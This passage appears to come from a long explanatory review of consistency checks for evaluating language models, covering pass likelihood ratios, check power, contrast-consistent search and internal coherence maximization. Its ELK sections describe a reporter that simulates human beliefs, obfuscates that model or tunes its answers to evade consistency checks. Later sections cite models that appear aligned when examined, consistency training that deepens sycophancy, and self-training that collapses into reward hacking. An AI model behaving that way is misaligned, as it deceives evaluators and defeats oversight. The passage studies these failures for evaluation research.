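| 132 easy | 11.2 | 6.8 | −0.5 | 16.5 |
| 32 medium | 6.7 | 15.0 | 6.4 | 34.3 |
| 36 hard | −5.6 | 8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| 36 hard, scored more leniently | 8.9 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 11.5 |

The gap shrank in most groups, and on hard questions it reversed for three of the four models. The reversal came from the scoring and disappeared under a rule that gives credit for shared words. The original rule marked 52 of the 61 consistent answers to hard questions wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were right in different words, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The other 70% were real errors, so consistency on a hard question was still a poor reason to trust the answer.

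Mehta also compared two ways of using three runs. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed gave 87% to 88% accuracy for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Requiring agreement made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Pro.

The likelihood ratio puts these results on one scale. It is the odds of a right answer after a pass, divided by the odds before:

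| What counts as a pass | Model | Wrong overall | Wrong after a pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agent runs agree (Mehta) | Gemini 3 Pro | 27.7% | 26.6% | 1.1 |
| 80% of 50 samples agree (Ding) | GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% | 1.2 |
| Answers to four versions agree (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.5 |
| 80% of 50 samples agree, with step-by-step reasoning (Ding) | GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 28% | 1.9 |
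| Three agent runs agree (Mehta) | Llama 3.1 70B | 24.4% | 12.8% | 2.2 |
| Nine judges agree (Kohli) | Nine models | 28.0% | 9.1% | 3.9 |

The tasks differ, so the order of the rows means little. But none of these passed checks multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by more than about four, so an evaluator who seriously doubted an answer before the check should still have seriously doubted it afterwards.

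### Ranking models and judging answers

A check can rank models well and still be useless for judging a single answer. For example, a set of about equally difficult questions might be easy for model A, harder for B and hardest for C. Difficulty makes a model more likely to be wrong and to contradict itself, so A might answer 10% of the questions wrongly and fail a consistency check on 10%, while both rates might be 20% for B and 30% for C. If the failures are unrelated to the errors within each model, passing the check doesn't make a given model's answer more likely to be right.

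The failure rates rank the three models correctly. But 10% of A's answers are wrong whether they pass or fail, so the check doesn't help decide which of A's answers to trust. If the set mixed easy and hard questions, A's wrong answers would fail more often than its right ones, because both errors and failures would be more common on the hard questions. The check would then be detecting hard questions, and someone who already knew which questions were hard would learn nothing from it.

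In Mehta's study, the correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's consistency and its accuracy fell to 0.01 after a correction for difficulty. Mehta attributes this to the model's high accuracy, which left little variation to explain. Some of the correlation remained for the other three models.

The correlations between coherence and Brier scores in forecasting were also measured across forecasters, so they support ranking forecasters more than trusting any one forecast. Ranking is easier partly because chance errors average out over many questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded about 53,000 benchmark questions five times each. Accuracy fell, but the ranking of 34 models stayed fairly stable. Those models ranged from chance level to 87% accuracy, so many answers could change without altering the order.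 Mehta's four models were much closer together, at 72% to 82%, and scoring one run per question put them in the wrong order 29% of the time.

More consistent models can also make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a medical concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. They compared how often each model agreed with itself to how often it reproduced mistakes from a collection that physicians had validated. After they corrected for accuracy on medical exam questions, an increase of 0.1 in agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

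This relationship held only between models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about that concept (p = 0.66). The study also covered only ten models, and the link weakened substantially without one of the 12 tests, in which a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. A model that approves of whatever it reads would score well on consistency and might also readily repeat mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. Their result is a reason not to choose a clinical model for its consistency, but it does not show that consistency causes mistakes.

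### What a clean record proves

Sometimes a model passes every test. If it fails a share r of such tests, it passes n independent ones with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all of n independent tests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A model that passes all of 300 independent tests probably fails fewer than 1% of such tests.

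The bound holds only if the tests are independent, so 30 questions with ten rewordings each do not count as 300 tests. It also applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Passing every exam question does not bound the failure rate on customers' questions, which may differ in topic and wording.

Above all, the rule bounds how often the model fails the check, which may be much less often than it is wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, makes a similar point about trials that report no harm: readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For a model, the relevant number is the check's power s, the share of wrong answers that fail it. The failure rate is at least s times the error rate, so after n passes and no failures

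error rate ≤ 3/(sn)

If a check has a power of 40%, as in the financial study, 300 passes without a failure are consistent with an error rate of up to 2.5%. If its power is 5%, the error rate could be as high as 20%. If the power is unknown, a clean record puts no limit on the error rate.

### Measuring a check's power

One way to measure power is to plant errors and count how many the check flags. For example, if an evaluator puts a mistake into each of 200 correct pairs of answers and the check flags 120 of the pairs, its power against those mistakes is 60%.

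Planting errors works well for testing checks on a single output, such as whether a route starts in the right city. For consistency checks, the result depends on how the evaluator plants the errors. If two answers both say that a bridge can carry 25 tonnes and the evaluator changes one to 40, the check will catch the conflict, but it will miss the error if the evaluator changes both to 40. The evaluator could therefore get almost any detection rate by choosing the mix of these two kinds of error, and the right mix depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes, which is unknown. Planted errors can still show that a check is broken if it misses conflicts it should catch.

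A labelled sample can be used to estimate a check's power, the share of the model's own mistakes it catches. Zhang and colleagues recommend using such a sample to estimate how many errors pass a consistency filter before relying on it in a new field. At their rates, 200 randomly chosen answers would include only about 17 wrong ones, so if the estimated power were 40%, the true power could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

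Sampling passes and failures separately is more efficient. Suppose the evaluator labels 200 answers that passed and finds 12 wrong (6%), then labels 100 that failed and finds 34 wrong. If 90% of all answers pass, wrong answers that pass make up 5.4% of the total and wrong answers that fail make up 3.4%. The check's power is then 3.4/8.8, or about 39%. The 12 errors also give a direct estimate of the error rate after a pass, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 10%. If none of the 200 had been wrong, the rule of three would have given an approximate 95% upper bound of 1.5% on that error rate, whatever the check's power.

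When nobody can label the questions of interest, evaluators have to measure a check's power on similar questions with known answers and assume that it carries over, which it may not. In the financial study, the check caught 52% of the errors on the easier of the two CFA exams, 42% on the harder one, and only 17% on FinQA's calculations.

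## Whether properties can single out the intended task

A model can pass one check and still be wrong, because most checks miss some errors. An evaluator may hope that a combination of checks will do better, since a model that follows the wrong rule should fail at least one of them. This hope rests on an argument:

1. Correct answers to the intended task have properties P₁ to Pₙ.
2. The answers to every rival task lack at least one of these properties.
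3. The model's answers have all of them.
4. Therefore, the model is doing the intended task.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Sound checks guarantee premise 1, and evaluators can test premise 3 on as many questions as their resources allow. Premise 2 is much harder to establish, because it covers every other rule the model might follow, including rules that nobody has thought of. Premise 2 holds for Freivalds' test but not for the linearity test, which 2ⁿ functions pass. We can count the sets of answers that pass to see which of these cases factual questions resemble.

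### Counting the answers that fit together

Suppose the owner of the diamond asks five yes-or-no questions. Question A is whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and question B is whether the camera is showing live pictures. The others are whether A is false, whether A and B are both true, and whether at least one of them is true. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to answer, but only four obey the rules of logic:

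| What the answers describe | A | B | Not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, live pictures | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond there, old recording | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Diamond gone, live pictures | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diamond gone, old recording | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The rules reject 28 of the 32 sets, so a model that answered at random would pass only one time in eight. The remaining four are all logically possible, so we cannot use logic alone to determine which one describes the actual vault.

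Facts are logically independent if every combination of them is possible. With k independent facts, 2ᵏ sets of yes-or-no answers obey every logical rule, and one of them is true. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers all depend on the same ten facts, including a question about each fact. Then 1,024 sets of answers pass, and 1,023 of them contain errors, even though random answers would pass with a probability of only 1 in 2⁹⁰. Adding questions about the same facts would make random answers even less likely to pass, but there would still be 1,024 passing sets.

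An anchor, a fact or label obtained independently of the model, does remove some. If a guard opens the vault and finds the pedestal empty, only the last two rows of the table are left. The answer to A is then no, so "not A" must be yes, "A and B" must be no, and "A or B" must have the same answer as B. This settles three of the five answers, and the other two depend only on B.

Each anchor that settles another independent fact halves the number of sets left, so ten independent facts require ten such anchors. Other anchors can rule out more or less than half. Learning that "A or B" is false leaves only one row, while learning that "A and B" is false rules out nothing if the guard has already seen the empty pedestal.

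### Penalising the human simulator

When a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera an old recording, the human simulator gives the answers in the top row and the direct translator gives those in the bottom row. The two disagree on all five questions, but each set of answers obeys every logical rule. The simulator's answers are coherent because, in the Bayes-net example, all the beliefs of the person it simulates come from a single probability distribution. Asking more questions about the same video will therefore never reveal an inconsistency in its answers.

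Christiano and colleagues look for differences in how the two arrive at their answers. They call the part of the system that answers questions the reporter, and the part that predicts the video the predictor. Each of their proposals penalises a reporter that lacks some property the direct translator should have. For each one, they or the Alignment Research Center, in its review of the prize entries, describe a rival that could escape the penalty:

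| Property to reward | Why the human simulator should lack it | How a rival could still win |
|---|---|---|
| A short rule | It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary | With a large enough predictor, the dictionary is longer than the model of a person |
| Little computation | It has to work out what a person would conclude, while the translator can look up finished results | Looking up a fact in an enormous predictor may take longer than simulating a person |
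| Reliance on early steps of the prediction | It needs the finished video | If the thief disables the camera first, what people will believe becomes certain before the theft does |
| Answers that vary with hidden facts | It gives the same answer whenever two videos look alike | The simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers |
| No use for predicting people | Its workings contain a model of a person | An obfuscated simulator hides that model so well that no other program can make use of it |
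| Answers that change smoothly | If thieves raise a screen faster and faster, its answer flips once the camera misses the movement | If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" is a small change, so the translator's answers jump too |

The penalty on long rules is a version of the expected-complexity argument, and it fails because the intended rule may be the longer one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Suppose people see only large moving objects, while the predictor tracks every cell. The translator's dictionary has to specify every cell of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules for how the objects behave, and their length grows more slowly.

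Christiano and colleagues consider the penalty on computation more promising, because they could not rule out that, on some set of training questions, translating would need less computation than simulating a person.

They also propose comparing answers across different cases, since the human simulator treats each case separately. In their example, the vault's system has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems wrong. Some plans repeatedly access one memory location, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns such plans a 49% chance of tampering. People notice the repeated access but see no significance in it, so they still estimate 1%.

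For these plans, the predictor predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers a successful defence and tampering equally likely. The human simulator therefore assigns each explanation an average probability of about 25% across many such plans, but assigns almost no probability to both happening. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, with no such conflict. An evaluator could treat a strong negative correlation between the explanations as a sign of a human simulator.

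A more elaborate simulator could avoid detection by looking for such correlations and adjusting its answers to remove them. It would have to identify where people's expectations are wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model only twice the size of the human one might find enough of these mistakes, while the predictor could be a trillion times larger. Cheating could then take much less computation than translating.

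The check also relies on people's expectations about the world, and people make systematic errors. Truthful answers will violate some of those expectations, and a simulator that adjusts its answers to fit them may violate fewer. The check is then unsound and favours the simulator, just as mistaken labels do. Christiano and colleagues have "very little idea" whether this problem is fatal to consistency-based methods.

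These counterexamples do not show that real systems will behave this way. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe any possible case where it fails, however unusual. Their argument therefore shows that the properties are not guaranteed to pick out the right rule, but it does not show how often they would do so in practice. Experiments on real models give some evidence about this.

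### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) presented an early method that looks for truth inside the model instead of in its answers. They based it on premise 2, and argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share, so a search for those properties should find truth.

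Their method, contrast-consistent search, adds "Yes" to a question to make one text and "No" to make another. It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes each text. It then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word itself is no longer an obvious difference between them. Finally, it trains a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probe's output for "Yes" and p⁻ its output for "No", training minimises the average of

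L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns 50% to everything, which would otherwise have a loss of zero. For example, the loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards certain words, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers placed wrongly answered questions before the real ones, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it was evidently not just copying the model's answers.

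The loss does not distinguish true from false, because exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves it unchanged. A probe that marks every true statement as false and every false one as true therefore scores just as well as one that marks them all correctly. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate, so their otherwise unsupervised method needed labels for this one choice. They point out that statements joined by "and" could in principle show which reading is right. If A is true and B is false, then "A and B" is false. Reversing all three truth values would make "A and B" true and A false, which is impossible.

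Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not the only feature with a perfect score. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Let p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0, and min(h, 1 − h) = 0

so the loss is zero. For N questions, there are 2ᴺ features of this kind. This matches the count for N independent facts, because the loss connects each answer only to its own opposite.

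The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a formula as simple as the probe's can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The probes' accuracy in judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than guessing. From many of the random starting points, contrast-consistent search instead identified the added word perfectly.

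In another test, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random, and the probes learned to predict it. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, which made this result likely. A third test included a general description of Alice's views but never gave her opinion of the item in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still predicted her opinion on the topic that the description covered.

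Burns and colleagues' own results also suggest that consistency contributed little. A standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most, without requiring probabilities to add up to 1, reached 70.1% accuracy. Both methods probably find whatever feature is most prominent, and in the original tests that feature was usually related to the truth.

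### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a different property. If a set of labels reflects one concept that the model understands, then the model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

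Here P(yᵢ | …) is the probability that a pretrained model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. I(D) is the number of logical conflicts, such as two different answers to the same problem both labeled "correct". The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the probabilities and the number of conflicts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two make the same kind of comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false, but only four of them make exactly one claim in each pair true. Two of those four favour the honest option in one pair and the dishonest option in the other, so they do not reflect one clear concept. Of the remaining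 two, one labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, and the other labels lying and cheating as more harmless. Both are logically consistent, but the first fits the model's understanding of "harmless" better.

There are far too many sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with about eight random labels and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
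2. Resolve any logical conflict by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
3. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers U(D), keep it only with a certain probability, which is smaller for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models trained on these labels with that of models trained on labels from people or answer keys:

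| Task | Labels from people or answer keys | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers that include common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not reported |

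The second row is encouraging. A model that reported popular beliefs would do badly on questions about common misconceptions, so the method seems to have found something closer to the truth. However, a model that predicted what a careful fact-checker would write could also get 90.9%, so the result does not rule out every kind of human simulator. The questions may also have appeared in the models' training data, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge but could not check.

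Wen and colleagues also tested the method without the logical rules. Results on the misconceptions got only moderately worse, but when comparing replies, the search nearly always gave everything the same label. They concluded that the rules mainly prevent this collapse, and that mutual predictability explains most of the method's success. So the intended concept emerged because it was already present in the model and natural to it, not because the logical rules had eliminated the alternatives.

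The method fails if the model would not expect the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to judge which of two poems was better without providing this preference. It did no better than guessing. An evaluator who saw only the labels could not have detected this failure from the labels' score, because labels based on another idea of good poetry can be just as predictable. Wen and colleagues say that people still have to check whether the model has understood the task as intended.

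### Stress tests in 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued that earlier tests had been too easy. In those tests, truth was the most prominent feature, the examples were balanced between true and false, and the model could work out the answer to every question. They built tests without these advantages and ran them on Llama 3.1 models. The methods they tested included bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples, reads its own labels and then labels the examples again, but not internal coherence maximization, a related method that needs more compute. In other work, the two methods had produced labels of similar accuracy.

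Some of the tests added a distracting feature. In one, the model had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen one. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense usually by less than two, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed a fix for probes that follow the wrong feature. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the professor test and found no appreciable improvement.

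Another test used real political statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, almost every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exception was a method that combines many probes, but it did not do reliably better on the other tests.

In the tests with unbalanced examples, the task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that relied on them scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, which is surprisingly good given how different the subject is, but only 0.67 with the smaller model. In the test of factual statements,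 however, the same kind of probe tracked political leaning, so training on easy labels did not reliably prevent a probe from learning the wrong feature.

The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the opinions. All the unsupervised methods, and those that learned from easy labels, were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics, or more so. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Marking answers this way is a clear example of a rival task with coherent labels, since anyone who saw a few of the labels could predict the rest.

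The tests have limits because the models date from 2024, the mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial, and the researchers did not test methods that retrain the whole model. More sophisticated consistency properties might also do better. But the researchers could not have seen the failures without labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that someone who used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice might learn only after a disaster that it did not work.

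### How many rivals a real model might learn

The counting argument gives every coherent set of answers equal weight, but training does not choose among them at random. Most of the 1,023 wrong sets in the example with ten facts describe arbitrary false worlds. To answer consistently from one of them, a model would have to maintain a detailed representation of that world alongside the one it uses to make predictions. There may be only a few wrong sets that a real model would readily learn, such as the answers that the labellers believe, that a character in the prompt believes, or that one political side prefers.

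If so, the hopeful argument needs only a weaker version of premise 2, that every rival the model is reasonably likely to have learned lacks at least one of the properties. This could be true even if many less likely rivals have all of them. But it is a claim about particular models, so it needs evidence from cases with known answers. The evidence so far is mixed. Internal coherence maximization found the intended concept on four tasks, while similar methods often found something else in tests designed to cause that error.

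Evaluators can also rule out a rival once they have thought of it. They can detect a probe that follows Alice's opinion by reversing that opinion, keeping the review the same and seeing whether the output changes. A check for political leaning could use true and false statements from both sides. Each added check rules out some rivals, and passing all of them becomes harder. A model whose answers stay coherent under every kind of questioning must have learned a lot about what the words mean to people.

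Christiano and colleagues draw another reason for hope from complexity theory. A verifier with little computing power can check far more claims by questioning two powerful but untrusted parties who cannot communicate than by questioning one. Each party's answers have to fit the other's, but neither knows what the other was asked. A reporter that answers each case without seeing the others is in a similar position. Its answers would have to be consistent across a huge number of possible comparisons, and answering truthfully could be the easiest way to achieve that.

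The checks may leave many closely spaced possibilities, rather than a few widely separated ones of which the truth is the easiest to learn. One reporter could be honest about everything except the diamond, another could simulate people on two topics, and so on up to a complete human simulator. If the topics are independent, all of these reporters are coherent, so the checks rule out none of them. The remaining errors are then also the hardest to notice, because the checks have already removed every implausible answer.

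Adding checks cannot rule out one alternative to the intended task, which is to give whatever answer would look right to people after any investigation they could carry out. More checks make such answers harder to produce, but by definition no check that people can carry out will reject them. The answers are false only when investigation would never reveal the truth, as when a thief has left no trace, or when the truth would look wrong to the investigators.

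Christiano and colleagues suspect that some cheating strategy of this kind always exists. Otherwise, they argue, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people also use other principles to choose between consistent accounts, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may still give honest reporting a large computational advantage over cheating.

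### True under some interpretation

Logic also helps explain why coherent sentences may fail to match the world. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language for describing objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation. So a consistent but false story about the vault is still true under another interpretation, such as one in which its words refer to whole numbers and their properties.

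This is a problem for translating a predictor's internal state into English. Suppose the predictor has one variable for whether the diamond is on its pedestal and another for whether an egg is in its cup. A translator could map "diamond" to the egg and "pedestal" to the cup. It would then output "the diamond is on the pedestal" whenever the egg is in the cup. Its answers would be consistent with one another, and each would accurately reflect something the predictor represents, but the owner would learn nothing about the diamond.

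Labels soon eliminate accidental mistranslations like this one. Suppose the predictor has a million yes-or-no variables unrelated to the diamond, and each matches any given label half the time. Each label then eliminates about half of the variables that remain, leaving about 125,000 after three labels and about one after 20. But a variable for what the labellers would believe matches every label they give, however many there are. To eliminate it, evaluators need anchors from cases in which people who watched the video would be wrong.

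Christiano and colleagues considered one way to get such anchors. A person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the case truthfully. The operator might think of three weaknesses in the camera and use one of them, while an observer who thinks of three others notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong, so the label counts against it. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses that any operator might think of, gets every such case right. It would still be wrong about a theft that used a weakness no human could have thought of, and no operator could stage such a theft to label it.

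## What happens when models are trained to pass

Coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate, but researchers measured this on models they had not trained to be coherent. Once developers reward a model for passing a check, it may learn to pass without becoming more accurate, in which case the earlier correlation is a poor guide to its accuracy.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies the negation and paraphrase rules perfectly, and a model can benefit from moving only part of the way there. Suppose training multiplies every forecast's distance from 50% by a factor s below 1, so that p becomes 0.5 + s(p − 0.5). If p is the original forecast for an event and q the original forecast for its negation, the new forecasts miss a total of 1 by

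s|p + q − 1|

If a model moves all its forecasts towards 50% by the same proportion, the gap between its forecasts for two paraphrases of a question shrinks by that proportion too. Training for consistency therefore rewards every small step towards 50%, whatever the questions are about. For example, a model might give an event a 90% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening, which add up to 120%. Halving their distances from 50% gives 70% and 40%, which add up to 110%. The violation is half as large, but if the event happens, both forecasts are now further from the truth.

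This kind of training lowers the likelihood ratio for a pass by raising the pass rate of wrong answers. In the financial study by Zhang and colleagues, the ratio was about 1.5. If training raised the pass rates of right and wrong answers to 99% and 95%, the ratio would fall to 1.04, and a pass would be almost no evidence that an answer was right. A failure would still prove an error, because the soundness of a check depends on what correct answers must be like, which training does not change.

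### Asking a model to be consistent

Fluri and colleagues tested a cheap substitute for training in 2023. They instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to begin each forecast by writing down the opposite question, and then to answer both together. A second prompt asked the models to restate the question in a standard form and answer that version. The table shows the share of strong violations, meaning those above 0.2:

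| Model and prompt | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, write the opposite question | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, restate the question | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, write the opposite question | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, restate the question | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

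The first prompt helped both models on the negation rule, but GPT-4 did no better on the other two rules. Its results there look worse, though each difference comes from only five sets of questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo violated Bayes' rule less often with either prompt, so the gains sometimes carried over. The second prompt did not work even for the task it was designed for, partly because the models did not restate different paraphrases the same way. Fluri and colleagues call the result "a small bit of evidence" that improving consistency on one check need not improve it in general.

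### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a system that corrects a model's forecasts without retraining it. ArbitrageForecaster works as follows:

1. Ask the base model for the probability of the event in question.
2. Pick a rule and generate the related questions it needs, such as the negation of the original.
3. Ask the base model each related question separately.
4. Find the coherent prices at which a trader would make the largest guaranteed profit against these forecasts, and take the price for the original question as the new forecast.
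5. If there is another rule to apply, repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new forecast, giving it more weight because it now contains information from several questions.

For a paraphrase, step 4 amounts to averaging the two forecasts on the log-odds scale, so 50% and 60% become about 55%.

The output can still be inconsistent. Suppose the base model gives a question 50%, its paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. The system averages the first two to answer the original question and the last two to answer its paraphrase, which gives about 55% and 65%. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the system to its own output, up to four times. They prove that if the forecasts settle on values strictly between 0 and 1, and the related questions are always generated in the same way, violations of that rule shrink to zero.

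Using all ten rules takes 49 model calls per question. Four levels of repetition would take 49⁴ calls, or almost 6 million, at an estimated cost of $2,500 per question even with the small model GPT-4o mini. The researchers therefore tried only three rules. The table shows results on the news questions after four rounds of adjustment to fit the rule or rules named at the top of each column. "Weighted average" is the rule that combines P(A given B) and P(A given not B).

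| | No adjustment | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the negation rule | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Failed the paraphrase rule | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Failed the weighted-average rule | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Failed the limits on P(A and B) | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Average violation, all ten rules | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
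| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment reduced failures of the rule it targeted. Adjusting for the negation rule alone would have looked like a great improvement to an evaluator who checked only that rule, but it raised the average violation across all ten rules by about half and made the forecasts less accurate.

The average violation roughly doubled for the "B but not A" rule and for the simpler of the two rules that multiply conditional probabilities. It rose by about 60% for the more complex one. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails exactly these three rules, so the adjusted forecasts may have moved towards 50%. That can't be the whole explanation, because P(A and B) also broke its limits more often, which such a shift would not cause.

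Two of the adjustments improved accuracy by 5% to 6%. Yuan and colleagues got a similar gain with GPT-5.1 by averaging ten forecasts for the same question, so the benefit may come from combining several forecasts rather than from coherence. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on rules they did not use. They warn that a model trained on consistency could exploit the consistency measure, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target.

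### The case for training on consistency

Neither of these experiments changed the model, and training might work better. *Position* argues that developers should try it, because some faults appear only when someone compares several answers. For example, a sycophantic model changes its answer when the user expresses an opinion, though each answer may look reasonable on its own. *Position* also argues that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than writing a good one.

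One of its proposals is to maximise

L(θ) + λE[φ]

where L(θ) is an ordinary training objective for a model with parameters θ, φ is 0 for a consistent set of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one, E[φ] is its average, and λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective is there because a model could satisfy φ with answers too cautious to contradict each other. An alternative is to train on consistency afterwards while penalising large departures from the original model.

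*Position* expresses the hope that the training will generalise to relations it did not include, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow others. The results for ArbitrageForecaster give this hope little support, but they do not refute it, because ArbitrageForecaster corrects a model's output without training the model. *Position* also acknowledges that a model might become consistent by following a coherent but unsafe policy, such as appearing aligned whenever anyone examines it. It cites *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) as evidence that consistency training can increase sycophancy in models that researchers use to study such faults.

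### Rewarding agreement with the majority

The largest body of evidence on training comes from mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times. They used the most common answer as the label, without an answer key, and trained the model by rewarding every attempt that matched it.

At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new competition problems as it had been before training. With two of the three training sets, it essentially matched the best results of a model trained on correct answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving gradually. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the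 same final answer to almost every problem.

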